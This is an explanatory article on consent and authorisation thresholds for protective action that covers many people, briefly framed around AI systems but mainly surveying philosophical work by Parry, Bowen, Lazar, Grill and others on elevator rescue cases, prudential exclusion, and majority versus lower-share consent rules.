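# Consent and authorisation thresholds for AI systems that protect populations

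## What is the problem of protecting many people when not all agree?

A consent threshold is the number or share of people who must agree before someone may act to protect their whole group. A protective action is a step that prevents harm to others and may itself harm or endanger someone. When such an action can only cover everyone in a group or no one, the question arises of where to set the threshold. Groups rarely agree unanimously, so somebody will usually receive protection they rejected or go without protection they wanted.

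Suppose five people are riding in an elevator. A man who hates them begins to saw through the cable, and a passer-by with a rifle can save them by shooting him dead. One of the five wants her to shoot, but the other four, deeply committed to non-violence, tell her not to. She cannot save the one without saving the other four. The philosopher Jonathan Parry set out the general problem behind such cases in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017). The elevator example comes from a longer draft of that paper and is adapted from one by Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman. Parry thinks it clear that the passer-by may shoot, even though four of the five people she would save have told her not to.

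AI systems raise the same question because one system can act for millions of people, and some protective steps it might take would cover all of them or none. The theory comes mostly from writing on armed rescue and humanitarian intervention (the use of force inside another state to stop grave abuses there), so applying it to software needs a separate argument.

### The basic terms

Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a person may sometimes kill a culpable attacker (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Defense*, 2021), but the grounds and limits of that permission are hard to explain. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* lists four conditions on which philosophers generally agree: the defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the attacker's, the force must be proportionate to the threat,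 and it must be necessary to avert it. None of these conditions concerns what the person in danger wants, which is unsurprising, since someone who defends herself has already decided that she wants to be defended.

Other-defence is the defence of one person by another, as when a stranger drags a mugger away from a woman. The people the defender tries to protect are called the beneficiaries.

An attacker is liable to defensive harm if harming him proportionately would not wrong him. The man sawing at the cable has made himself liable to be shot, but a mechanic working beside him has not. Liability removes an objection to using force, but Parry argues that it does not give a reason to use force. If the passengers could step out at the next floor with almost no risk or inconvenience, the passer-by should let them do so and not shoot, even though the attacker would be just as liable.

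Proportionality requires an action to do enough good to justify the harm it causes. It is proportionate to sprain an attacker's wrist to stop a murder, but not to kill a pickpocket to save a wallet. The calculation includes harm to bystanders, who have no causal connection to the threat. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* argues that a defender must give the attacker's interests less weight than a bystander's in this calculation, so a defender who could hit only the attacker should not choose a shot that might also hit someone nearby just because it would do slightly less total harm.

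Since a bystander is not liable to any harm, harming one needs a different kind of defence, a lesser-evil justification, which claims that harming an innocent person is permissible because it prevents much greater harm. The usual example is diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. According to *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the harm to the bystander must be substantially less than the harm prevented, so a rescuer may not kill one bystander as a side effect of saving one life. The elevator case needs no lesser-evil justification because the rifle harms only the attacker, but it would need one if the passer-by had to use a grenade with a mechanic in range.

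A refusal is valid if the person refusing is competent, informed and uncoerced. For example, a patient validly refuses a blood transfusion if she declines it because of her religion, understanding that she will die without it, but not if she declines because a relative has threatened her. Some philosophers would also exclude refusals made for immoral, trivial, silly or inauthentic reasons. Parry leaves this open because which refusals count is a separate question from how to combine the ones that do. A reader who thinks pacifism is a bad reason to die can therefore substitute a refusal they respect and still accept that there is a problem about groups.

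### The consent requirement and its weaker form

In a variant of the case, the elevator holds one passenger instead of five, and that passenger refuses rescue. Many philosophers think it would be wrong for the passer-by to shoot, because the decision about how to defend a person's life belongs to that person. This judgement rests on the consent requirement, the principle that defending other people is morally justified only if they consent to it.

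If the consent requirement is sound, a third party may not always do for a victim what the victim may do in self-defence. In the elevator case, the attacker has no complaint against either the passenger or the passer-by, but the passenger may still forbid the passer-by to do what the passenger would be free to do alone. The requirement therefore conflicts with one reading of a remark by Judith Jarvis Thomson, on which a third party may do on a victim's behalf whatever the victim may do to an attacker. If that reading were right, the ethics of defending others would follow directly from the ethics of defending oneself.

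As worded, though, the requirement is far too strict. Someone who comes upon a man about to stab a sleeping stranger cannot get the stranger's consent in time, so the requirement would forbid her from defending the stranger. It would also forbid defending anyone who is unconscious. Parry therefore weakens it, so that other-defence is justified only if the beneficiaries do not validly refuse. He points to medicine, where doctors may treat an unconscious patient who urgently needs help, provided that she has left no earlier instruction against it. He still calls this the consent requirement for convenience, but grants that "the absence-of-valid-refusal requirement" would be more accurate.

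Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, handles the sleeping stranger differently. He keeps consent as the rule and makes an exception for people who are in no position to give or refuse it competently. For them a rescuer may go ahead if, for example, she expects to avert a serious harm and has no evidence that they would object. (Bowen also distinguishes a "weak" from a "strong" consent requirement, but he means something else by it: his weak version demands consent only where the defence itself puts the beneficiary at risk.)

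The two repairs give the same result for the sleeper but differ on people who are awake and able to answer yet stay silent. Their silence blocks the defence under Bowen's wording, but not under Parry's, since they have not refused. This difference hardly matters with one beneficiary, because the rescuer can usually ask again, but with a large group it can determine whether the defence is permitted. Suppose an organisation asks 1,000 people at risk whether they want protection, and 50 say yes, 30 say no, and 920 could answer but don't. Only 5% have consented, which is far short of a simple majority, but 97% have not refused, which would meet almost any threshold.

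A later textbook chapter, *Intervention and Consent* (Parry, 2025), describes this as a choice between an "opt in" and an "opt out" model. Parry treats opting in as the normal standard for interfering with people for their benefit, and opting out as a concession to bad circumstances, such as an oppressive regime that stops its citizens from saying what they want. The case for the weaker opt-out model rests on people being unable to answer, so it gives much less support to a rescuer who had the time and means to ask but preferred not to.

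### From one beneficiary to many

Even the weaker form says nothing definite about the original elevator. Have "those to be defended" refused? Four of them have. Parry calls situations of this kind multiple-victim cases and identifies them by four conditions:

1. An attacker threatens several people with unjustified harm.
2. A rescuer can prevent that harm by using defensive force against the attacker.
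3. The rescuer can defend any one of the victims only by defending all of them.
4. Some of the victims consent to the defence and others refuse.

Parry discusses only cases in which the attacker threatens all his victims at once, but allows that the threats could also come one after another.

Parry's large-scale example is a state that considers invading its neighbour to stop the neighbour's government from persecuting an ethnic group. He asks what it would take for the invasion to have the consent of the people it is supposed to help. Perhaps 70% of them approve and 30% protest, or 20% approve and 80% refuse, or only a tiny handful, which he later puts at 1%, want rescue at all. Each of these divisions could arguably satisfy the consent requirement, which gives no way to choose among them. Parry finds this awkward because people find the demand for consent most compelling in cases of mass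 intervention, where it offers the least guidance.

There is no agreed aggregation principle, meaning a rule for turning individual acceptances and refusals into one decision for the group. Allen Buchanan, whom Parry quotes, doubts that there is a principled way to say how widespread consent must be. Others have proposed requiring consent from a majority, from a single person, or from a share of the group that increases with the harm the rescue would do.

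Parry's third condition creates the difficulty. If the five people were in separate elevators, each with its own attacker at the cable, the passer-by could save the person who wants saving and respect the wishes of the rest. Each person's answer would apply only to that person, so nobody would need to count the answers. A bodyguard is divisible protection in this sense, because a person can decline one without affecting the neighbours. A flood barrier at the mouth of a valley is indivisible, because it protects every house behind it or none.

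When protection is indivisible, whatever the rescuer does will go against someone's wishes. If she shoots, four people survive by means they rejected, and if she does not, the fifth dies for a principle he or she does not share. These are different kinds of complaint, and it would be a mistake to assume they are equally serious.

Whether protection is divisible often depends on how the protector designs it. A filter for fraudulent messages can let each user turn it off, while disabling the server that sends the messages protects every recipient at once. A town might offer places in a shelter instead of building a wall. The divisible version may be slower, more expensive or less effective, and sometimes it is too much worse to be a real alternative. But a protector who chooses the indivisible version for convenience creates the disagreement that a threshold is then supposed to settle. It makes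 sense to look for a divisible version first and consider thresholds only for the protection that remains all or nothing. Partial division also helps, because if the barrier can protect one valley without the next, only the answers of people in that valley matter.

### Permission, vote and authorisation

Writers on this subject use "consent" for at least three things. Individual permission is what a person gives or withholds about her own life and interests, and ordinarily nobody else can give it for her. A group's vote turns many people's choices into one decision that applies to the whole group, including those who voted against it. Institutional authorisation is permission to act on a group's behalf, given by a body entitled to decide for the group, such as a parliament or a court.

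An official British peacekeeping manual, which Parry quotes, shows how easily different kinds of consent can be confused. According to the manual, success depends on the cooperation and consent of most of the local population and of the leaders of the main ruling authorities. "Consent" here covers both something close to a vote and something close to institutional approval, and the passage does not mention individual permission.

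Permission and voting also rest on different values. Parry observes that one can defend the consent requirement by appeal to a community's right to govern itself or to each member's authority over his or her own life. The second defence still applies where the first does not. Strangers connected only by a common danger may not form a political community with a will of its own, but the rescue still interferes with each of their lives.

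In Jeff McMahan's *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality*, an intervention counts as humanitarian only if the country's government has neither requested it nor consented to it. Force that a government has agreed to counts as assistance. So when philosophers ask whether a humanitarian intervention has consent, they must mean the consent of the people. The question of who may authorise force has a separate and older history. Benbaji's *Legitimate Authority in War* (2015) traces to Augustine, Aquinas and Pufendorf the doctrine that the right to start a war belongs to the sovereign. Another 2017 article by Parry describes that doctrine as dealing with the distinct question of who is engaging in violence. The beneficiaries' wishes may bear on the answer, but a sovereign can authorise a war opposed by many of the people it protects.

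The two inquiries do overlap in one respect. In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, Lazar argues that there is a moral objection to fighting without authorisation from the community one claims to fight for, and that this objection counts against the war's proportionality. On his account, a lack of authorisation makes a war harder to justify but does not necessarily rule it out.

The three senses can give different answers about the same rescue. If the five passengers took a vote, the result would be four to one against. If the passer-by asked each of them for permission, one would give it and four would not, and she would still have no rule for combining their replies. If she were a police officer, her force might already have authorised her to shoot, before any of the five stepped into the elevator.

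## Why should a person's refusal count against protecting them?

Counting refusals across a group makes sense only if a single refusal carries some weight. The simplest test is the elevator with one passenger, which Parry calls Elevator 1. The passenger, a committed pacifist, tells the passer-by not to shoot, and his refusal is valid. Jeff McMahan finds it "intuitively obvious" that it would be wrong to defend someone in this position.

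In a footnote, Parry says that refusal seems to him most clearly decisive when the attacker has a partial excuse (ignorance, duress or immaturity), when the threatened harm is not lethal, or when attacker and victim have a special relationship. An example is a mother who begs a stranger not to hurt the confused teenage son who is attacking her. As described, the case of the man at the cable meets none of these conditions, so it is harder than it looks. But the consent requirement does not depend on this case, because it requires only that some refusals of defence be binding.

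Parry's second case, from medical ethics, is less disputed. A patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, though his doctor could give it easily and safely. Even Danny Scoccia, who defends "hard" paternalism (the view that it can be right to override a competent person's choice for that person's own good), would see it as a serious objection to his theory if it allowed the doctor to go ahead. In both of Parry's cases, a person will die unless someone else steps in, their life is worth saving, and they refuse the help. If anything, the transfusion should be easier to justify, since it doesn't require killing anybody.

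This comparison has an obvious weakness, because a forced transfusion puts a needle in the patient's arm, while the passer-by's bullet touches nothing that belongs to the passenger. Perhaps the doctor wrongs the patient only by violating the patient's body, in which case we can learn little from it about the elevator case. A longer draft by Parry has an example that helps answer this objection. Tony, an expert in nutrition, knows that his diet will kill him early and has decided that he prefers a shorter life with plenty of chocolate. Sally is worried about him and buys all the chocolate in every shop in town. She does not touch Tony or take anything he owns, but Parry thinks she clearly acts wrongly. The comparison between the patient and the passenger will be less persuasive to a reader who finds Sally merely annoying.

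In a companion case from the same draft, Benny volunteers for a medical experiment that will shorten his life by a year and help to cure a disease he does not have. Sally locks him in his house so that he misses it. Both agree that the experiment would be bad for Benny, so what she does cannot be wrong because it second-guesses his judgement about what is good for him.

### The power of prudential exclusion

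Parry explains all these cases by proposing that people have a power of prudential exclusion ("prudential" means "to do with one's own welfare"). This power lets a person forbid others to justify an action by its benefit to that person. He models it on ownership. A man may not take his neighbour's car without asking, even if he means to return it washed and with a full tank. On his view, others also need permission to use a person's welfare, which they do whenever they justify an action by its benefit to that person, so carrying on after a valid refusal is a kind of trespass.

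In the elevator, the attacker's liability removes the main objection to shooting him, but it is not itself a reason to shoot, and his death still matters. If a victim can save herself from a gang by killing one member, she may not kill them all, even though every one of them is liable. The passer-by therefore needs a positive reason strong enough to justify a killing. Usually that reason is too obvious to state, since the shot will save the victim's life. In Elevator 1 the passenger's refusal rules out that reason. Unless the passer-by has another, nothing outweighs her serious reason not to kill.

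An attacker can be liable to a harm that nobody is justified in inflicting, so McMahan's account of liability does not defeat the first step of this argument. McMahan holds that a person is liable to a harm only if inflicting it serves some further goal, such as saving a victim. If liability already includes a good enough reason for the harm, it looks like a complete justification, and the victim's consent would add nothing. Bowen answers with a case in which stopping an attacker would save the victim but also kill a bystander. The attacker is liable because harming him would achieve a good proportionate to what he suffers, but harming him would still be wrong because of the bystander.

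A refusal excludes the victim's good from the reasons for protecting her, rather than just weighing against it. Most people think a patient's refusal of a transfusion still holds when her life is at stake. If refusals were only weighed against benefits, a large enough benefit would override them, so a refusal could block treatment for a bad back but not treatment needed to save the patient's life. The philosopher Daniel Groll describes a competent person's choices about her own welfare as exclusionary reasons, a term that Joseph Raz made prominent for reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Similarly, an executor has to follow a will without comparing its terms with her own view of which heir needs the money most. Parry does not insist on Groll's account. He claims only that the person's good no longer helps to justify what others do, whether one calls that exclusion, cancellation or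 silencing.

### Acting for the refuser's good and for someone else's

The best evidence for the power comes from a pair of hospital cases in which a man breathes the same gas against his will. In Medicine 1, Bob will die unless he inhales a medicinal gas. He competently refuses because it contains a substance his religion forbids him to ingest. The doctor pumps the gas into his room anyway and saves his life.

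In Medicine 2, Bob has only a slipped disc, which leaves him unable to move. Dave, in the next bed, wants the medicine and will soon develop a lifelong debilitating condition without it. There is no time to treat Dave separately, so the doctor fills the ward with the medicine as a gas, and Bob breathes it too, despite the same religious objection. Parry stipulates that breathing it burdens Bob enough that he has no duty to accept it for Dave's sake.

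Parry thinks the doctor clearly wrongs Bob in Medicine 1 but may well act permissibly in Medicine 2, and that there is at least a significant moral difference between the cases. This is odd if all that matters is how much good the doctor does, because Bob suffers the same intrusion in both cases, and saving his life in Medicine 1 is a greater good than preventing Dave's disability in Medicine 2. The power of prudential exclusion explains the difference. Bob can stop the doctor from appealing to Bob's own survival, but he can't stop the doctor from appealing to Dave's health, which still counts and may be important enough to override Bob's rights.

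The doctor's intentions might instead explain the difference. In Medicine 1 the doctor intends Bob to breathe the gas, while in Medicine 2 this is a side effect of treating Dave, and many philosophers think intended intrusions are harder to justify than side effects. The two explanations differ on a third case. Suppose Bob needs the gas to live, as in Medicine 1, and Dave has a headache that the gas would cure. The doctor's only aim is to cure the headache, so Bob's breathing the gas is a side effect. Curing a headache is far too small a benefit to justify gassing a man who objects, and it would be strange if adding Bob's own survival to the benefits could justify it. The problem seems to be counting a benefit that Bob has refused, whatever the doctor intends, and this favours Parry's explanation.

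Why would people have such a power? Parry sketches five grounds and does not claim the account is complete:

- A person is bound up with her own good at least as closely as with her body, over which she already has rights of control.
- The power serves autonomy, because it helps people to live by their own values and protects them from control by others.
- People have an interest in not having their good used to justify goals they do not share, even when their refusal changes nothing about what others actually do.
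- The power makes some relationships possible. If anyone could act for a person's good without permission, there would be nothing special in letting a friend or a carer do it.
- People are more than containers of welfare. Without the power, there would be no significant difference between overriding Bob's rights to save Bob and overriding them to help Dave.

The last of these is the most closely connected to the hospital cases. The others explain why the power would be worth having, which gives some support for thinking it exists, but many powers that would be worth having do not exist.

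### Does the rescue have to be dangerous?

In the cases so far, the rescue has posed no physical danger to the person who refuses it. Bowen asks whether a refusal counts only when the rescue endangers the person refusing. In a case he calls Risky Other-Defense, an attacker is about to paralyse a woman from the waist down and has a 99% chance of succeeding unless a rescuer shoots him. The shot carries a 5% chance of costing her the use of one arm. She competently refuses. Almost anyone would think the shot worth the risk for her sake, and the rescuer could permissibly take it if she were unconscious. But Bowen thinks shooting would wrong her once she has refused.

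This case supports what he calls the weak consent requirement, under which a rescuer needs the beneficiary's consent if the rescue puts the beneficiary at risk of harm. The attacker has lost his right not to be harmed, but the woman still has her right not to be put at risk.

In a second case, Pacifism, the threat is the same but the rescuer can stop the attacker at no risk to the woman, who refuses because she is a pacifist. The weak requirement permits this rescue. Bowen thinks it is still wrong, and anyone who agrees needs the strong requirement, which requires consent whether or not the rescue endangers the person being rescued. (Both versions make the exception, described earlier, for people who cannot give or refuse consent.) In Elevator 1, the rifle endangers only the attacker, so the weak requirement would let the passer-by shoot. A reader who thinks the passer-by may not shoot is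 relying on the strong requirement.

For the strong requirement, Bowen uses Parry's power of prudential exclusion, which lets a person rule out a benefit to herself as a justification for harm. The woman in Pacifism can complain that the rescuer justifies a killing by its benefit to her, when she doesn't want that benefit used this way. In the risky case, she can also complain about the danger to her arm. In another of Bowen's examples, stopping the attacker would break a bystander's arm. That harm would be proportionate to preventing the victim's paralysis, but she refuses because she doesn't want anyone else hurt for her sake, and her refusal excludes the benefit that would have justified it.

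Bowen does not settle on either requirement, though he thinks the strong one gives a fuller account of what consent does. His main subject is humanitarian war, which nearly always endangers the people it is meant to save, so either version will do for his purposes. The choice matters for safe rescues, however, and his own account of the weak requirement gives some reason to accept the strong one. He says that when a rescue is risky, the woman's refusal preserves her right against the risk and also stops the benefit to her from counting. The second effect is important because near-certain paralysis is so much worse than a 5% risk to one arm that the benefit, if it counted, might well outweigh her right. But if her refusal can exclude a benefit when the rescue is dangerous, it is hard to see why it could not do so when the rescue is safe.

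### Lazar's objection: a life keeps its value

In the same article that discusses a community's authorisation of war, Seth Lazar argues that victims have no general veto over their own defence. He starts from the idea that a person's life has agent-neutral value, meaning that it gives everyone a reason to protect it, not just that person or their family. Because a person cannot "by mere fiat" stop their life from being good in this way, Lazar concludes that any suitably placed third party may defend them, whatever they say. He allows that something like the consent requirement may apply in a limited range of cases, where the justification for killing depends on a reason that only some people have, such as a special relationship with the victim.

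Parry has three replies. The first is that a refusal can make defence wrong without reducing the value of the life. The refusal creates a new consideration against acting, which defeats the reason to save the life.

His second reply is that "agent-neutral" describes who has a reason and does not settle what can defeat it. A great painting may matter to everyone, but its owner still decides what happens to it. The example gives him limited support, because most people would let an owner lock a masterpiece away but many would want to stop him from burning it, and refusing a life-saving rescue is closer to burning it. His logical point doesn't depend on the example, though, since something else can still defeat a reason that everyone has.

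The third reply is the most damaging. The life of the patient who refuses a transfusion also has agent-neutral value, so Lazar's argument would justify the doctor in overriding his refusal, and more easily than it justifies the passer-by in shooting, since the transfusion kills nobody. The argument seems to justify interfering with people's choices whenever doing so would leave them better off. Anyone who accepts Lazar's conclusion about the elevator but still wants to protect the patient's right to refuse has to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

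Lazar has defended something close to Parry's power. In unpublished work that Parry learned of while finishing his paper, Lazar argued that people's rights over themselves extend to their interests, so a person's choice partly determines whether her interests count for or against an action. Lazar was not discussing rescue; he was explaining why people may favour or sacrifice their own interests even when this does not produce the most welfare overall. But if a person's choice can affect whether her interests count, it is difficult to maintain that a rescuer may always count them.

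### Is preventing an injustice reason enough?

Unlike the patient in the hospital, who faces an illness, the passenger in the elevator faces murder. So perhaps the passer-by could shoot to prevent a serious injustice rather than for the passenger's sake, and the passenger does not seem entitled to exclude that reason. Seana Shiffrin similarly argues that a state that refuses to enforce an exploitative contract need not be protecting the person who signed it from a bad choice, because it also has a legitimate interest in not being an accomplice to exploitation.

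The philosopher Cécile Fabre would deny that the passer-by can claim this reason so easily. In her view, justice requires that the victim decide whether to bring it about. Parry mentions this answer but does not rely on it, and he concedes part of the objection. A passer-by who shoots only to prevent an injustice is not being paternalistic, since she is not acting for the passenger's good. But she still needs a justification for killing someone, and a different motive does not give her one. The question is whether preventing an injustice could justify the killing even if the passenger's survival counted for nothing.

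Parry thinks preventing injustice does not matter enormously, and argues from a case called Rock Rescue, which he adapts from McMahan and Peter Singer. Betty sees two rocks falling from a cliff and has time to vaporise only one. The wind has dislodged the first, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A villain has pushed the second, which will kill a third person. If preventing injustice mattered enormously, Betty ought to stop the villain's rock. Parry thinks she clearly ought to stop the first, and McMahan says it would be "perverse" not to. Parry adds that even if each rock threatened just one life, it is not obvious that she should prevent the murder rather than toss a coin.

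Frances Kamm agrees about Rock Rescue but thinks it may be permissible to prevent the smaller, unjust harm when the rescuer can prevent the unjust act itself and not just its effects. Parry finds this implication strange, because what Betty may do would then depend on whether she could also vaporise the stick that the villain was about to use to push the rock.

Parry also adds an injustice to the hospital case. In Poisoned Patient, an enemy has poisoned the man who refuses the transfusion, and the doctor could give it without the man ever finding out. Giving it would now prevent a murder, but Parry thinks this makes it little easier to justify. If preventing a murder cannot justify even a secret transfusion, he argues, it can hardly justify killing someone. He acknowledges that one of the journal's editors was less sure that treating the man would be wrong.

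These cases show that preventing injustice counts for less than one might expect, but they don't quite settle Elevator 1. In Rock Rescue, a broken leg outweighs the extra importance of stopping a murder rather than a fatal accident. The gang example shows that a liable attacker's life counts for something. The argument works only if the attacker's life counts for more than stopping the murder does, and neither example compares the two directly. Poisoned Patient is also different because a transfusion invades the body of a man who has done nothing wrong, while the man at the cable has lost his protection against being shot. Parry's argument is most convincing when the attacker has a partial excuse, because his life then weighs more heavily against the shot. This fits the footnote about where refusal seemed to him most decisive.

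Another reason to harm the attacker might be that he deserves it. *Defensive Desert* (2026) argues that desert can help to justify some kinds of defence, in particular defence that seems futile. This reason does not depend on any benefit to the victim, so the victim's refusal would not exclude it. It would still have to be strong enough to justify a killing, and a reason that helps to justify defence may not be enough to justify it alone.

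Parry accepts that when force would harm the attacker only slightly, reasons unrelated to the victim's good can be enough to justify it despite the victim's refusal. If a rescuer can stop a murder by spraining the attacker's wrist, she may be allowed to do so even if the victim validly refuses. Preventing a serious injustice might justify the sprain, and so might the benefit to the attacker of not becoming a murderer. Brownlee's *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker* (2020) discusses the idea that concern for an attacker can count in favour of using force against him. This exception for minor harms makes Parry's view more plausible, because a consent requirement that protected a would-be murderer from a sprained wrist would be hard to believe. It also means that a refusal carries less weight when the rescue would hurt the attacker less.

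The exception may permit serious harm when there are many victims. Suppose an attacker is about to kill 100 people, and all of them validly refuse defence. If preventing one murder would justify spraining the attacker's wrist, preventing 100 might justify much greater harm, perhaps even killing him. Parry is open to this, but says it depends on very difficult questions about how harms and injustices add up, which he does not try to answer.

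## Must a majority, or another fixed share, of those at risk agree?

The simplest way to combine many people's answers is to decide in advance what share of the group must agree, then count. If one person's refusal carries weight, it seems natural that the refusal of most of a group should carry weight for the group. Parry calls the usual version the Majority Consent Requirement, which permits the defence of a group only if a majority of its members, or some larger "super-majority", consent or at least do not validly refuse. Parry rejects the requirement, as do most philosophers who have examined it closely, but some of the reasons people find it attractive survive the objections.

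### Why a fixed share is attractive

One argument appeals to collective self-determination, a community's right to run its own affairs. Armed interventions usually do more than stop an attacker. As Parry's textbook chapter notes, they often have far-reaching effects on local political institutions, which residents have a strong interest in shaping. If the community should decide such matters and its members disagree, a vote is the familiar way to settle them.

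Another argument for a simple majority is that it is fair. When protection is indivisible, people who disagree must all live with the same outcome, and counting each answer once privileges nobody. A simple majority also treats a yes and a no alike. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 refusals out of 100 outweigh 66 acceptances, which favours leaving things as they are. Under a 25% rule, 25 acceptances outweigh 75 refusals, which favours acting. Anyone who proposes one of these shares should explain the number, whereas someone who proposes half can say that neither answer should be favoured.

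The third argument concerns fighters who claim to act for a people. According to Parry, Christopher Finlay, Michael Gross, Lionel MacPherson and Eliav Lieblich think that an armed group must be representative of the population it claims to defend. Parry considers majority support a natural reading of "representative", though not the only one, and says that many of their examples suggest something like it. James Pattison has made a similar case about states that intervene abroad. Yitzhak Benbaji, whom Parry quotes, goes further and says that the groups for whom others fight may veto practically any defensive war, including a war of national defence. Some writers extend the idea to unarmed help. Scott Wisor holds that if the intended beneficiaries of an aid project oppose it, this is a near-decisive reason to drop it, even if it would do a great deal of good.

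These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. The argument from representation applies to people who claim to speak for a group, as a rebel army does when it calls itself the army of the people. The passer-by at the elevator makes no such claim, so an objection to false claims of representation doesn't apply to her. Benbaji gives the veto to groups, but doesn't say in this passage how many members must object for the group to count as objecting.

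The argument from self-determination also reflects the views of only some defenders of a consent requirement. Massimo Renzo's *Revolution and Intervention* (2020) points out that certain theorists who made consent a condition of intervention meant the consent of the regime's individual victims, not that of the political community, because they valued respect for individual decisions. That value gives much less support to a vote. If each person has authority over her own life, it is hard to see why 51 people's decisions about their lives should settle the matter for the other 49.

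### What each share lets people block

The number of people who must agree also determines how many refusals can block the protection. If *k* of a group's *n* members must agree, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough. For a group of 100 in which everyone answers, the main options give the following numbers.

| Rule | Must agree | Refusals that block | Most people it can protect against their will |
|---|---|---|---|
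| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| 25% share | 25 | 76 | 75 |
| One willing person | 1 | 100 | 99 |

Requiring unanimity ensures that nobody receives protection they have refused, but it lets any one member block protection for everyone else. Under a supermajority rule, a sizeable minority can block it, and under a simple majority rule, half the group can. If only 25% must agree, blocking takes a very large majority, and if one willing person is enough, it takes the whole group. Each step down the table reduces the number of people who can lose protection they wanted because others refused, and increases the number who may receive protection they rejected.

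In the elevator with five passengers, only the rule in the last row lets the passer-by shoot. One passenger in five is 20% of the group, which is too few even for the 25% rule.

### Group consent in public health

A fixed share might be expected to work best as a threshold in public health, where measures seldom involve killing anyone and often apply to everyone or no one, as when a town adds fluoride to its water supply. Kalle Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asked when a policy-maker may treat a divided group as having consented to a rule that restricts everyone's options.

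The earlier liberal writers Richard Arneson, Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg dealt with this question quickly. Each argued, roughly, that such a rule is not paternalistic if its purpose is to benefit the people who want it. Arneson's example was a ban on duelling. A man who would accept a challenge to save his honour may still prefer that nobody be able to challenge him, and a ban made for the sake of such men is not paternalistic even if a few others would like to keep duelling. Dworkin said much the same about adding fluoride to water. Grill objects that this overlooks the minority, who lose an option against their will whatever the rule's purpose.

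Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, later argued that a single action can be paternalistic towards some of the people it affects and not towards others. Similarly, in the elevator case, a passer-by who shoots only to save the fifth passenger is not being paternalistic towards the other four, but she still does what they told her not to do.

Grill also warns against confusing group consent with democracy. A majority vote in a legitimate parliament may be able to justify a restriction, but not in the way consent does. In medicine, a patient's own informed consent justifies treatment, and other patients could not give that consent by voting.

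*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* tests a series of rules based on shares, and the first difficulty is people's motives. If every yes counts, people who never gamble can help to ban gambling for the good of those who do, which is the kind of interference that a consent requirement should prevent. A rule could instead require 70% of the group to accept the ban for their own sake, but then five extra supporters can defeat a ban that would survive four extra opponents. For example, a community of 24 might have 20 addicted gamblers who want the ban for themselves, two people who hardly ever gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two keen gamblers who oppose it. The ban passes with 83%. If five more people arrive who rarely gamble and support the ban for the sake of others, the figure falls to 69% and the ban fails. If four keen gamblers who oppose the ban arrive instead, the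 figure is 71% and it still passes.

Leaving the altruists out of the count removes this oddity but creates another. In a group with a million altruistic supporters and three other members, those three alone would decide whether the group consents. Grill considers giving altruistic answers less weight, which may be reasonable, but the rule would then no longer be a simple share.

The second difficulty is more serious, because it remains even when everyone answers for their own sake. Grill imagines a Spartan barracks whose warriors tend to spend their afternoons lying around in the courtyard, which a proposed decree would ban. The ban would make little difference to 81% of them, who would walk in the fields instead, and they like its spirit. The other 19% find the training almost unbearable and get through it only because of their afternoons together in the courtyard. In an Athenian barracks,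 the proposal is to build a courtyard. There, 81% are close to despair for lack of company and conversation, while 19% dislike the idea on principle but would only have a slightly longer walk to the fields, which they don't mind. Both proposals pass under an 80% rule, but Grill thinks only the Athenians can reasonably count as having consented. If two in every hundred Athenians switched from support to opposition, the Spartan ban would pass and the Athenian courtyard would not.

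Grill concludes that a rule for group consent must consider how much each side stands to gain or lose. But if the rule counts everyone's net gains and losses, including gains to people who said no, consent no longer matters. The rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a group "consents" to whatever benefits it overall. Grill describes an alternative that leaves out benefits to people who refuse them and costs to people who accept them. He leans towards counting net effects but leaves the choice open. The alternative is close to Parry's power of prudential exclusion, although Grill's examples involve cigarettes and courtyards rather than attackers.

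### One willing passenger

Parry thinks the passer-by may shoot in Elevator 2, the five-passenger case, although four of the five (80%) refuse, and even if all five belong to one family. In a similar case in his textbook chapter, a kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group, and only one of them wants to be rescued. Parry reports that most people think a rescuer with a rifle may shoot the kidnapper.

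He then adds more people who refuse. In the earlier paper it still seems clear to him that the passer-by may shoot when those who refuse greatly outnumber the one who consents. In the later chapter he is slightly more cautious, and allows that a very large number of extra refusals might make the rescue wrong. The earlier judgement rules out every fixed percentage, because however low the share, enough extra refusals will make one willing person fall short of it. A 1% rule, for example, permits the rescue when one person in a group of 100 is willing, but forbids it when the group grows to 101. Someone who shares only the more cautious judgement could keep a very low percentage, but would have to justify the number.

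A majority rule goes wrong in the elevator case because it gives consent and refusal equal weight, although the people on each side have very different things at stake. The four who refuse have a real complaint if the passer-by shoots, but the shot puts them at no physical risk, and four such complaints together do not seem as serious as a death. The case therefore proves little about rescues that would injure the people who refuse them.

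Bowen reports a political example from Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman. Suppose the American Confederacy had successfully seceded and kept slavery, and the North was considering an invasion to abolish it. Under a majority rule, the North could invade only if most of the slaves welcomed the invasion. Altman and Wellman find this requirement implausible.

In this example, the slaves who refused liberation might have been threatened or kept in ignorance, in which case their refusals would not be valid and the majority rule would not count them. An invasion would also kill many people, probably including slaves, and those who didn't want to run that risk would have a much stronger complaint than the pacifists in the elevator. The example is most persuasive if we assume that the refusals are valid and that the war is otherwise justified. Under the majority rule, a woman who wants to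 be free must then stay enslaved because most of the people enslaved with her oppose the invasion, and it is hard to see what gives them that authority over her.

### The dominion objection

Altman and Wellman's general complaint, which Bowen calls the Normative Dominion Objection, is that no group has "this type of normative dominion over its members". A person may decide whether others defend her own life and basic rights, but not whether they defend someone else's. Any rule that lets some members of a group forbid the rescue of others seems to let them make that decision for someone else.

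Bowen points out that lowering the share doesn't avoid the problem. If only 25% of the group must agree, then 76% can still prevent the rescue of everyone else. Altman and Wellman's central claim is that human rights violations matter enough to override a majority's preferences, and Bowen sees no reason why a supermajority's preferences should be harder to override. The objection therefore applies to every threshold that refusals could realistically prevent a group from reaching. Bowen does not accept it as a reason to ignore refusals. He thinks others' refusals can sometimes make it wrong to rescue willing people, but he bases this on the harm and risk involved, not on a fixed share.

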